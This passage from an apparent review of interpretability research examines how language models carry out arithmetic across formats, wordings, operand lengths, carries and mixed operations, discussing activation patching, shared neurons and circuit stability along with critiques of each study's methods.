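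Something similar could happen in arithmetic. A circuit might contain only the connections needed to carry two operands from fixed positions. If a word problem mentions 44 apples, 22 more apples and 3 pears, and the circuit has no connection for the 3, then the 3 can't affect the circuit's answer, although it might lead the full model to a wrong one. Rai and colleagues' circuits are less prone to this mismatch because they include each edge at all token positions or at none. To check for such mismatches, Nainani and colleagues compared how strongly each head attends to the relevant words in the isolated circuit and in the full model. The same comparison would be useful for addition circuits run on new wordings.

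Rai and colleagues' rule has a related weakness, because it penalizes a circuit for scoring too low but not too high. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for box questions with eight objects scored 1.98 on questions with two objects, while the two-object circuit scored 1.11 on them. That counts as a successful transfer, though the eight-object circuit's logit difference is far from the full model's. On eight-object questions, the two-object circuit scored 0.68 and the eight-object circuit scored 1.06, so the pair counts as one-way transfer.

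Wu and Barez propose a measure that treats deviations in both directions alike. In terms of the usual faithfulness score, it is

deviation faithfulness = 1 − min(|1 − faithfulness|, 1)

They designed the measure for single prompts, so applying it to averages gives only a rough estimate. It changes the score of 1.98 to 0.02 and the score of 1.11 to 0.89, and the pair would fail in both directions. The choice of measure matters much less for addition, where all of Rai and colleagues' EAP-IG scores lie between 0.90 and 1.03.

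## Moving activations between arithmetic prompts

A circuit that scores well on new prompts may still perform a different computation on them. Activation transfer tests this more directly by copying activations from one prompt (the donor) to another (the target). If activations from a line of Python have the expected effect in a word problem, the later parts of the model can use them in both contexts.

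### Neurons shared by symbols, code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita looked for the neurons behind the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each operation and format, they took 200 problems that the model solved, using half to find the neurons and half to test them.

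They first trained classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. At the last token of Llama-3-8B, accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19 in all three formats. The formats also agreed in the smaller models, at layer 18 in the 3B model and layer 14 in the 1B model. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers then searched only the MLP neurons at the last token from layer 16 onwards, in two stages:

1. Attribution patching gives every neuron an approximate score, and the top 2,000 in each layer go through to the next stage.
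2. Activation patching measures the effect of each of these neurons exactly, and the top 200 in each layer make up the list for that format.

In the first stage they ranked neurons by their mean score plus one standard deviation, to favour large and consistent effects. But adding the standard deviation ranks neurons higher when their effects vary from problem to problem, so it doesn't test for consistency. It may still suit heuristic neurons, which should matter only for some sums.

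The shared circuit consists of the neurons on all three lists. The overlap between the lists was highest when they contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and fell as the researchers added lower-ranked ones. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the shared circuit had 784 neurons. If these come from the top 200 in each of the 16 layers, each format's list has 3,200 neurons, about a quarter of which are on all three lists. Three random lists of that size would share fewer than one neuron on average.

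Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the shared neurons were enough. In the keep-only test, they replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with their average activations. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, it improved more slowly as the circuit grew. In the knockout test, they replaced only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

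The researchers based these scores on the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so the scores don't measure how often the circuit gets the answer right. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 19, but the highest logit is 20, for a wrong answer. The ratio is 0.95. If the ratio is 1 in the full model and 0.5 with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, even though its answer is wrong.

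Random neurons are again a weak control. A better control would be neurons that rank just as high but appear on only one format's list. If knocking those out impaired sums written in symbols as much as knocking out the shared neurons does, there would be little reason to regard the shared neurons as the core of the mechanism.

### Repairing wrong answers

Models often solve a problem in one format and fail in another. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. The gap between code and symbols was wider in the 1B model, which got 73.3% right in code and 21.0% in symbols.

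Naganna and colleagues transferred activations on up to 600 such problems in each direction. They copied only the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of wrong answers to symbolic addition and subtraction problems, whether the activations came from code or a word problem. It corrected 80% to 85% of wrong multiplications. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, but the results with code were uneven and got worse as the researchers copied more neurons. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost no answers.

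They conclude that failures in one format come mainly from different activation states of a shared circuit, and that arithmetic is "largely form-invariant at the neuron level". But the repairs may have a simpler explanation. Suppose the model answers 12 × 7 correctly in code but incorrectly in symbols. The neurons may already carry the answer 84 in the code run, so copying their activations would put 84 into the symbolic run.

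A donor prompt with different numbers would help to decide this. Suppose we move activations from 9 × 8 in code into 12 × 7 in symbols. If the model then answers 72, the activations carry the donor's answer, but if it answers 84, they restore some more general ability to multiply. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched operands in their methods, but their discussion of the results compares matched donors only with random neurons. We therefore can't tell from the repair rates which explanation is right.

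The first explanation seems more likely, at least for addition. Some of the copied neurons are in layers where a classifier can already read the answer. Almost 80% of the heuristic labels the researchers list for shared addition neurons in symbols concern the result, and the rest concern the operands. Neurons that promote results between 60 and 70 in the donor prompt should also promote them in the target prompt.

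Even if this is what happened, the two formats seem to represent the result in a common form, because activations from a Python prompt can only supply the right answer to a symbolic prompt if the later layers use them in the same way in both. The repairs don't explain why the model originally failed. An error anywhere in the calculation, including in reading the problem or bringing the operands to the last token, should leave the late neurons with the wrong activations. Those earlier steps may well use different parts of the model in different formats, as Mamidanna and colleagues' results on attention suggest.

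### Do the shared neurons follow the same rules?

Naganna and colleagues also asked whether a shared neuron responds to the same kind of pattern in each format. They applied Nikankin and colleagues' labelling rule to each format separately and grouped the labels into families, such as "result range" or "operand modulo". For Llama-3-8B, the table shows how often a neuron had exactly the same set of families in all three formats, and how often this would happen if the labels were shuffled among the neurons.

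| Operation | Exact match | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |
| Average | 30.6% | 2.7% |

Exact agreement is a strict test because a neuron can have several labels, and a single difference breaks the match. The average overlap between the families in two formats was 0.75, but some overlap is expected by chance because a few families are very common. For multiplication, the overlap was 0.76, compared with 0.57 when the labels were shuffled.

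The families are also broad. A neuron that responds to results divisible by 5 in code and by 8 in word problems would count as a match, because both are "result modulo" patterns. The method also produces some of the agreement, because the labels for results depend partly on which answer tokens a neuron promotes, and a neuron's output vector is the same in every format. Shuffling labels among neurons doesn't correct for this. So the comparison supports a rough similarity of function, but showing that the neurons follow the same rules would require comparing the specific ranges and remainders.

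### Moving the operation without the numbers

Using different numbers in the donor and target prompts avoids the problem of a copied answer. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this design on word problems. The model had to answer immediately, without chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

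The researchers built 3,600 one- and two-step problems from 1,200 templates and mainly studied an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B. They copied activations at the last token from a donor prompt to a target prompt, one layer at a time. In one example, the donor describes 5 + 3 and the target describes 11 − 7. The model should answer 18 (11 + 7) if only the operation transfers, and 8 (5 + 3) if the numbers transfer too.

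| Layer copied | Effect on the target, 11 − 7 | What the donor seems to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 | 18 becomes more likely, most of all at layer 14 | addition |
| 15 and 16 | 18 becomes less likely and 8 more likely | addition, and increasingly the numbers 5 and 3 |
| 18 | 8 is close to its highest probability | the result |

So information about the operation reaches the last token first, followed by information about the operands, and then the model computes the result there. This matches findings on bare symbols. In Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for Llama3-8B, the heads that copy the operands to the last token are also in layers 15 and 16.

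In the most convincing version, the donor is a word problem with letters instead of numbers, whose answer is x − y, and the target describes 5 + 3. Copying activations from layer 13 onwards makes 2 more likely, and at layer 15 the model gives 2 a higher probability than 8. The donor gives no values for x and y, so the model must have applied the donor's subtraction to the target's numbers. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same effect whether the two problems used unrelated templates or almost identical wording. Copying from multiplication and division problems with letters also changed the answers to addition problems.

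This is good evidence that the operation has a common representation across wordings. It doesn't show that the model uses the same parts to create that representation, because Cheng and colleagues copied whole layers. Different templates could still rely on different heads, as in the box task. The patching experiments also cover only English word problems, some with numbers and some with letters, and don't include code or expressions such as "11 − 7 =".

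Cheng and colleagues also tested problem setup and calculation separately to see where models go wrong. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models made fewer errors writing the expression than evaluating it. Writing out intermediate steps raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points on calculation, but by only 6.7 points on writing expressions with letters. These problems take two to eight steps, so the result may not carry over to single sums, but it suggests that wrong answers to word problems often come from the arithmetic rather than the wording.

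### Turning a sum into a month

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" Although this question contains no plus sign and its answer is a word, they found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that language models represent months as points on a circle, but the model does not answer by moving six places around it.

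They located the sum with distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions in the residual stream so that swapping activations along only those directions changes the answer in a predicted way. They ran it separately on each task, with up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. In every task, the MLP block in layer 18 combined the inputs at the last token.

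They then copied activations between tasks, using only the directions they had found. If the model stores an ordinary sum, copying from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February. At layer 18, the transfers gave the predicted month, weekday or hour in at least 40% of cases. Transfers into month questions succeeded about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without intervention.

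Transfer also worked in the other direction. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions about months into addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. For example, activations from "Six months after August" could produce 14 or 114. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in month questions because the sums are always small. The model never answered with a month. It also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March, so the transferred activations represented the sum and not just the month.

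The donor and target prompts here had different operands, and the answer matched the donor's, which makes it more plausible that Naganna and colleagues' repairs carried the answer across. Transfer can also locate an error. Llama-3.1-8B gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its activations into an addition prompt can produce the correct sum, 30. For months questions that the model got wrong, the transfer produced the right sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

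Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the block's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. When they selected neurons in the same way for the other tasks, all the neurons for months and weekdays, and all but one for hours, were among the 28. Each neuron's activity repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. These include the periods of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles. None of the neurons has a period of 7, 12 or 24, which would suit weekdays, months or hours. The neurons also mattered on prompt templates that Feucht and colleagues had not used to find them.

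These neurons help produce the sum in both kinds of task, but the form of their inputs differs. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream. When the problem adds a number to a month, day or hour, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends on the starting value and another that depends on the number to be added. In ordinary addition, both readings of all 28 neurons depend on both operands.

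This is the most detailed evidence that one mechanism handles quite different prompts, but it comes from a single model and covers one step in one layer. The researchers selected the neurons by how strongly they write to the directions that carry the answer, which could miss neurons that contribute less directly. They also didn't study how the model converts the sum into a month, or try questions that require counting backwards.

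### Addition in text that contains no sum

Researchers found a still wider range of contexts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied features, which are patterns of activity that a second model learns in order to approximate the original's MLP blocks. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", some features estimate the size of the answer. Another responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and contributes to an answer ending in 5. Together, these features lead the model to the answer 95.

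The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no addition problem. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements that each last 38 or 39 minutes. One begins at minute 6, so the table should continue with minute 45. The feature was also active in a list of references, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can find the year by adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995.

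To test whether the feature contributed to the year, the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This result rules out that the feature was active there by coincidence, and it shows why a circuit found on "a + b =" can be useful well beyond that template.

We can't tell from this evidence how common such reuse is. The researchers found these examples by looking at text where the feature was active, so they would have missed any additions the model performs without it. They also didn't establish how the model recognizes that a reference or a table requires addition, which must differ a good deal from reading a plus sign.

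### Shared neurons and low overlap

The shared neurons seem to conflict with de Varda and colleagues' finding that the circuits for digits and English number words overlap by only 0.145. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies include Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Writing numbers as words doesn't explain the low overlap by itself either, because Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found relatively similar circuits for digits and number words, including in Llama-3.1-8B.

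Kisako and colleagues used EAP-IG to find edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. Their prompts included "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is" and the same problem in words, with the answers "5" and "five". The circuits for these two forms overlapped more than those for most other pairs of tasks, and they showed similar patterns of success when run on the other tasks. Another task asked the model only to write the expression out in words. Its circuit differed from the one for calculating the same expression, so the similarity isn't due only to the input. However, in Llama-3.1-8B the circuit for writing out expressions also did reasonably well on calculations. Kisako and colleagues think that it contained unnecessary edges.

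| | Naganna and colleagues | de Varda and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | symbols, code, word problems | digits; English, Spanish and Italian number words | digits and English number words |
| Form of the answer | digits in every format | digits or words, depending on the format | digits or words, depending on the format |
| Parts compared | neurons | neurons | edges between components |
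| Where | last token, layer 16 onwards in Llama-3-8B | last token, all layers | whole model |
| Selection | top 200 in each layer | top 1% of the whole model | top 2.5% or 5%, or smallest faithful circuit |
| Problems | solved correctly | solved or not | 500 pairs per task, with 96.0% accuracy for digits and 85.2% for words in Llama-3.1-8B |

Kisako and colleagues probably found more similarity because they studied larger parts of the model. Li and Subramani showed that component circuits recur across prompts far more than neuron circuits do.

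The two neuron studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If 784 of 3,200 neurons occur in all three of Naganna and colleagues' lists for addition, any two of those lists must have an overlap of at least 784 / (3,200 + 3,200 − 784), or 0.14, about the same as de Varda and colleagues found for English. The real overlap could be much higher, but sharing about a quarter of the neurons is enough for Naganna and colleagues' main result. They asked whether the shared neurons are enough to do the arithmetic, while de Varda and colleagues asked what share of the important neurons recur. A minority of the neurons could be enough for late-layer arithmetic in every format, with the rest making smaller or overlapping contributions.

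The form of the answer may explain much of any remaining difference, because de Varda and colleagues' models had to answer number-word problems in words, while Naganna and colleagues' prompts all lead to digits. Feucht and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. In their questions, both the number of months and the answer are words, but the model still forms the same kind of sum at layer 18 as it does for digits, and only later converts it to a month.

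Such a shared step could easily go unnoticed when overlap is measured across all layers together. The top 1% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is almost 4,600 neurons, and the 28 addition neurons would make up about 0.6% of them, so the overlap would hardly change even if digits and number words shared all 28. De Varda and colleagues could test this explanation by measuring the overlap in each layer separately. If the explanation is right, the overlap should be higher around layer 18 than in the last few layers.

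The choice of problems may also matter. Naganna and colleagues compared circuits for correct answers in every format, whereas de Varda and colleagues' models typically got most problems in English words wrong. De Varda and colleagues did not report the overlap between the circuits from their accuracy-matched samples, which would help test this. Neither study measured a noise floor for its overlaps.

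No one has yet tested separately how the circuits depend on the format of the question and the format of the answer. Researchers could ask for the answer to "forty-four plus twenty-two" in digits and the answer to "44 + 22" in words, then compare the circuits layer by layer. They could also copy the shared neurons' activations between digit and number-word prompts with different operands, which would show whether those neurons carry a finished answer or help to calculate one.

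## Changing the size and number of the operands

Most of the studies of wording and format used sums of two short numbers. If a circuit found on these sums no longer accounts for the model's answers when problems have longer numbers, carries, more terms or several operations, the model may have switched to a different mechanism. It may also be using the same mechanism and getting wrong answers, as GPT-2 small did with its greater-than circuit when a sentence gave the end year first. Accuracy could drop in either case, so researchers need to test whether the model still uses the original circuit on the harder problems.

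### Where the tokenizer draws the line

Llama 3's tokenizer has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. It splits longer numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer makes every digit a separate token. The table shows how the two tokenizers split two sums, one on each side of 999.

| Sum | Llama 3 reads | Llama 3 must write | Gemma 2 reads | Gemma 2 must write |
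|---|---|---|---|---|
| 642 + 312 | 642, +, 312, = | 954 | 6, 4, 2, +, 3, 1, 2, = | 9, then 5, then 4 |
| 942 + 312 | 942, +, 312, = | 125, then 4 | 9, 4, 2, +, 3, 1, 2, = | 1, then 2, 5 and 4 |

At the equals sign, Llama 3 has to produce the whole answer to the first sum, 954, but only the first three digits of the answer to the second, 1,254. A neuron that promotes the tokens from 950 to 959 helps produce 954, but the corresponding neuron for 1,254 would have to promote 125. Larger operands also change the input. In "1042 + 312 =", the first operand is split into 104 and 2, so the token 104 stands for 1,040.

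If a circuit changes when Llama 3's sums pass 999, the cause may be the split of those sums into more than one token rather than their larger size. Gemma 2 has no such boundary, but every extra digit adds a token to the input or the output. In both models, the equals sign is the most convenient place to look for a circuit, and what the model has to predict there depends on the tokenizer.

### Phase transitions in Gemma-2-2b

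In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) varied the length of the operands in addition problems given to Gemma-2-2b. They divided the problems into 64 classes, one for each combination of a first and second operand with one to eight digits, and put two solved examples from the same class before each problem.

They call a model algorithmically stable if its circuits for all the classes are sufficiently alike:

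largest value of ρ(circuit for class t, circuit for class t′) ≤ ε

Here ρ measures how different two circuits are, ε is the greatest difference allowed, and t and t′ range over all 64 classes. If the circuits for two classes differ by at least ε, the model undergoes an algorithmic phase transition between them.

Accuracy fell as the operands got longer. It was higher when the longer operand came first, and it fell more slowly when one operand had a single digit. The researchers used this pattern to propose three phases: problems with operands of equal length, problems with a one-digit operand, and all other problems. They then used activation patching on 1,000 pairs of problems per class to score every attention head, and compared the scores across classes.

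The scores broadly matched the proposed phases. With operands of equal length, the most important heads were mostly in layers 14 to 17. With a one-digit operand, one group of important heads was in the early layers and another was in the later layers, and the heads differed depending on which operand was longer. In the remaining classes, the important heads were spread through the model and included many from the other two phases. Sun and colleagues think the model combines the other two circuits in these classes. They also suggest that the model computes longer sums by running the circuit for one-digit sums repeatedly, like a subroutine, but they did not test this.

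These results show that different heads matter for different operand lengths, but they do not show that the algorithm changes. The researchers scored only attention heads because they considered MLP blocks mainly responsible for retrieving facts. But the published accounts of arithmetic place the calculation in the late MLP blocks. Gemma 2 splits an eight-digit operand into eight tokens, so the heads have more positions to read from even if the later calculation is the same.

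The scores also average the effects over all the digits of the answer, and one-digit and nine-digit answers involve quite different mixtures of steps. The researchers judged the transitions from correlations and from a t-SNE plot, which places similar items close together and can make gradual differences look like separate groups. They did not set a value for ε or report how much two samples from the same class would differ. They acknowledge that they have not yet worked out which algorithm the model uses in each phase.

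### Circuit stability and longer sums

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, returned to the same model and the same 64 classes with a method that includes the MLP blocks. Instead of choosing a cutoff, Sun gives every edge e a score:

c(e) = average of [loss without e − loss of the full model]

Sun calls the whole list of scores a soft circuit. To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks the edges in each by score and calculates the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical. A model is circuit stable on a task if the average correlation between the subtasks' soft circuits is above a chosen threshold for every division into subtasks considered.

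Whether Gemma-2-2b has one addition circuit or five depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. With a similarity threshold of 0.4, the 64 addition classes formed a single family. With a threshold of 0.6, they fell into about five families: operands of equal length, operands whose lengths differ by one digit, a longer first operand, a longer second operand, and a one-digit second operand. Most of the families appeared as the threshold rose from 0.58 to 0.79.

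The correlations are also hard to interpret because they cover all of the model's more than 79,000 edges. Most edges presumably have little effect on a given sum, so their order may be largely noise. Sun made a better check for a few classes by comparing their 200 highest-scoring parts. The circuit for adding two seven-digit numbers shared many of these parts with the circuit for adding two eight-digit numbers, and Sun contrasts both with the circuit for adding a two-digit number to a seven-digit one.

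Sun argues that the families explain where the model fails. A model that used the fact that a + b equals b + a could swap the operands and use one circuit for both orders. Gemma-2-2b has different circuits for the two orders, and its accuracy can differ by more than 20 percentage points between them. Accuracy also drops steeply from sums of two six-digit numbers to sums of a six-digit and a seven-digit number, which belong to different families. But the 2024 study had already found that accuracy depends on the order of the operands, so Sun's explanation came after the fact.

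The evidence for prediction comes from accuracy within two of the families. Sun's reasoning is that a long sum consists of many one-digit sums, each of which the model gets right about 95% of the time. If a sum of two-digit numbers takes four such steps, the model should solve 0.95⁴, or 81%, of them. Sun fitted the curve

accuracy = b − c · 0.95^(a·x)

where x is the number of digits and a, b and c are chosen to match the data. The fit was excellent in both families, with an R² above 0.99. However, each family has at most eight lengths, and a curve with three adjustable numbers will fit almost any smooth decline over eight points. Sun fitted it to accuracies that were already known, and did not leave out the longest sums and try to predict them. The similarity between circuits does not appear in the formula either. It only determines which classes go on the same curve.

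A change of circuit is hard to interpret because it can occur with or without a loss of accuracy. In a further experiment, Sun had phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, evaluate logical expressions with and without parentheses. When the only operator was "not", parentheses made no difference to the right answer, but the circuit changed and accuracy fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuit also changed, but accuracy stayed about the same. A different circuit is appropriate in this second case because parentheses can change the answer.

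Sun also concedes that two different soft circuits may carry out the same procedure. So neither study can show whether Gemma-2-2b switches to a new mechanism for longer operands or keeps using the old one, which then fails. Running the three-digit circuit on eight-digit sums would help. If it reproduced the full model's wrong answers, the model would probably still be relying on it. If it did much worse than the eight-digit circuit on those sums, that would be evidence for a new mechanism.

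Such a test should keep the solved examples the same. In both studies, the examples changed in length along with the problem. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* that models pass information from the result of a solved example to the final equals sign. Some of the edges that distinguish long sums from short ones may therefore process the examples.

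### What a collapse in accuracy can show

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that a sudden collapse in accuracy on longer numbers is evidence that a model never learned to add in general. In their experiments, models added almost perfectly up to the operand lengths they had been trained on, but their accuracy collapsed beyond those lengths. Several known remedies moved the collapse to longer numbers but did not remove it.

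Barman and colleagues compare this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might have been following the rule "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for such numbers and 5 otherwise. Their past answers fit both addition and quus. Barman and colleagues think that a model with the general rule should get gradually worse on longer numbers, for example because of limited memory. A sudden drop in accuracy suggests instead that the model learned regularities that hold only for the lengths in its training data.

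That is plausible but not conclusive, because performance on longer sums also depends strongly on how a model represents the positions of tokens. A model could have a sound procedure for adding columns of digits but fail to identify which digits belong in the same column when the numbers are longer than any it was trained on. Its accuracy might then also drop sharply. Behavioural results of this kind can't distinguish the two explanations unless we also examine the circuit.

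### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

A model that handled each digit position separately could in principle extend its procedure to longer numbers by repeating it. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence of separate processing in models that read and write three-digit numbers as single tokens, so the input does not force them to separate the digits.

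The researchers used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions with three-digit operands and results, and no carries. They measured how well each MLP neuron's activation distinguishes between different calculations at one digit position. In 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, for example, the units calculation is always 7 + 1, so a neuron for the units should respond similarly to all three sums and differently to one that ends in 2 + 4. They used the Fisher score, which is high when a neuron's activation varies a lot between groups of problems with different calculations at that position and little within each group.

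They tested the resulting groups of neurons with activation transfer. In one example, the target was 347 + 231 = 578 and the donor was 261 + 512 = 773. Copying only the activations of the units neurons from the donor into the target should change 578 to 573, and it did. The next table shows how often, in 200 pairs of additions, such a transfer changed the intended digit of the sum and no other.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
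|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

There are 1,000 possible answers, from 0 to 999, so these rates are far higher than one would expect if the transfer merely disrupted the model. Transfers between subtractions also worked, but only 7.5% to 20.5% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter model. The reported rates use the Fisher-score threshold that worked best for each group, so they are probably somewhat inflated.

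The groups do not separate the digits cleanly, however. When the researchers transferred the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points and the other combinations of donor and target digits gained 18. The remaining 30 points must have gone to answers with at least one digit that matches neither sum. Together, the groups also contained an average of about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% to reproduce the model's answers. Many neurons in the groups may vary with a digit without contributing much to the result.

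Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons are fragments of these digit groups. They plotted some of the highest-scoring neurons and found one for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. The check is small and qualitative, but the finding fits their suggestion well, because whether a number is even depends only on its units digit.

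Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, gave a different result. At the equals sign, it had a large group for the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrank after a few layers, and none for the units. This makes sense because the model has to write only the hundreds digit at that point, and the tens matter only if they produce a carry. It presumably works out the units later. The two models have different tasks at the equals sign, so the absence of a units group does not mean that Gemma 2 adds in a fundamentally different way from Llama 3. The same caution applies to the comparisons of operand length in Gemma-2-2b.

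### Carries

The digit groups come from sums without carries, so they may be incomplete for sums with carries. To test this in Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues again used 347 + 231 = 578 as the target, but took the units activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 gives a units digit of 2 and carries 1. The transfer should produce 582 if the units neurons also pass on the carry, and 572 if they supply only the digit.

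The transfer mostly favoured answers like 572. Transfers from tens that carry into the hundreds gave a similar result. The researchers conclude that the model uses the same digit groups in sums with carries and a separate mechanism for the carry itself. The evidence for a separate mechanism is indirect, since they did not locate it. But it does show that a circuit found only on carry-free sums would lack something the model needs for ordinary addition.

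In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan reports that classifiers could detect the sums of single digits and whether there was a carry in the middle layers of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, but could detect the complete result only in deeper layers. This is consistent with the model adding digit by digit, though a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

Carries are also the best example of a mechanism that works on some sums and fails on others. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one digit ahead to decide whether a carry is coming. For example, a model that writes one digit at a time starts 147 + 255 by adding the hundreds, 1 + 2, and looking ahead to the tens, 4 + 5. The tens add up to 9, which is too small to carry, so the model may write 3. The correct answer is 402, because the units carry 1 into the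 tens, which brings them to 10 and carries 1 into the hundreds.

With two numbers and random digits, the next column leaves the carry undecided only when its digits sum to 9, which happens 10% of the time. With three numbers, that column can receive a carry of up to 2, so sums of 8, 9, 18 and 19 leave the carry undecided, and these occur 20% of the time. A heuristic that looks only at the next column therefore becomes less reliable as the number of terms grows, even if the circuit stays the same. *The Lookahead Limitation* reports that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

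On this account, difficulty depends on where the carries fall as well as how many there are. Data from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) are at least compatible with that. Accuracy was 97.7% to 99.6% for two-digit operands and lower for four and six digits, but among problems of the same length it did not fall steadily as the chain of carries got longer. Some problems with long chains were easier, possibly because the researchers constructed them and they were less varied.

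### Adding a third number

Polyakov and colleagues gave models one solved example before each problem with three numbers, which raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 30.0% to 76.7%. They studied only problems that the model solved with the example but not without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the numbers between 0 and 999, so each was still a single token.

With three operands, information followed broadly the same route as with two. In Llama-3.1-8B, information about the operands reached the equals sign in layers 14 to 16, compared with layers 15 and 16 for two operands. The steps after that were harder to identify. In Pythia-12B, the logit lens showed the full sum a + b + c at the equals sign and, in a minority of problems, the partial sums a + b and b + c as well.

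A model that added from left to right would need a + b but not b + c. The presence of both suggests that the model may combine the numbers in more than one way, or that it computes sums it doesn't need. The logit lens can't distinguish these possibilities because it only shows what is present. So there is good evidence that the same route to the equals sign is used with three numbers, and some evidence of additional steps there, but no demonstration that the answer depends on those steps. This agrees reasonably well with Rai and colleagues' finding that circuits for two-number problems also worked on three-number problems, and vice versa.

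### Mixed operations

The parts a model uses change most clearly when expressions have several operations. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on problems such as "(523 − 054) + 172 =". They kept all operands, intermediate results and answers below 1,000 and wrote 54 as 054, so that adding an operation did not also change the length of the numbers.

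EAP-IG scored every edge separately at each token position. The overall workflow was similar to the one for simple sums. Earlier heads related the operands and operators to each other, and later heads then brought the operands to the last token. But the important heads depended on the operation. Expressions with addition and those with subtraction shared many of them, as did expressions with multiplication and those with division, but there was less overlap between the two groups. One late head, in layer 32, brought operands to the last token in expressions with addition or subtraction, but had no effect or a harmful one when the expression contained only multiplication and division.

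This is good evidence that the model uses new parts for new operations. It doesn't establish a new procedure for that stage, since the different heads seem to do the same job of delivering operands. Li and colleagues found better evidence of a new step by copying the last token's activation into a run on "0 + (0 − 0) =" and checking which number the model then gave. For 9 of the 32 forms of two-operation expression, the bracket's value became readable first and then faded as the final answer appeared, which suggests that the model converts the bracket's value into the answer.

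The other forms did not follow this pattern. In 16 of them, the intermediate and final results became readable together, and in 7 the intermediate result hardly changed. Some forms were sorted oddly. For example, the model seems to work out a + b first in (a + b) + c but not in (a + b) − c. Either the model's procedure depends on what comes after the bracket, or the method misses some intermediate results.

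To test whether the final answer depends on the intermediate ones, the researchers switched off heads while the model solved (a − b) + (c − d). Switching off the 32 heads most important to the MLP block in layer 33, where the differences appear, made both differences less readable, from 47% to 27% and from 36% to 21%. The figure for the final answer fell from 81% to 26%. Switching off the 32 heads most important to layer 36 reduced it to 21% without making the differences less readable. These results are what one would expect if the model computes the differences first and then adds them. However, the main heads for layer 33 also deliver the operands b and d, which any procedure would need. A more decisive test would be to copy in the difference from another problem and check whether the final answer changes accordingly.

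The three patterns also appeared when the researchers wrote the expressions as a question about x, as a pair of equations and as a story about a share price. In the story, the final answers were less readable and varied more between expressions. The intermediate steps therefore don't seem to depend on one template, even though the heads involved change with the operation.

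## Fact recall across types of relation

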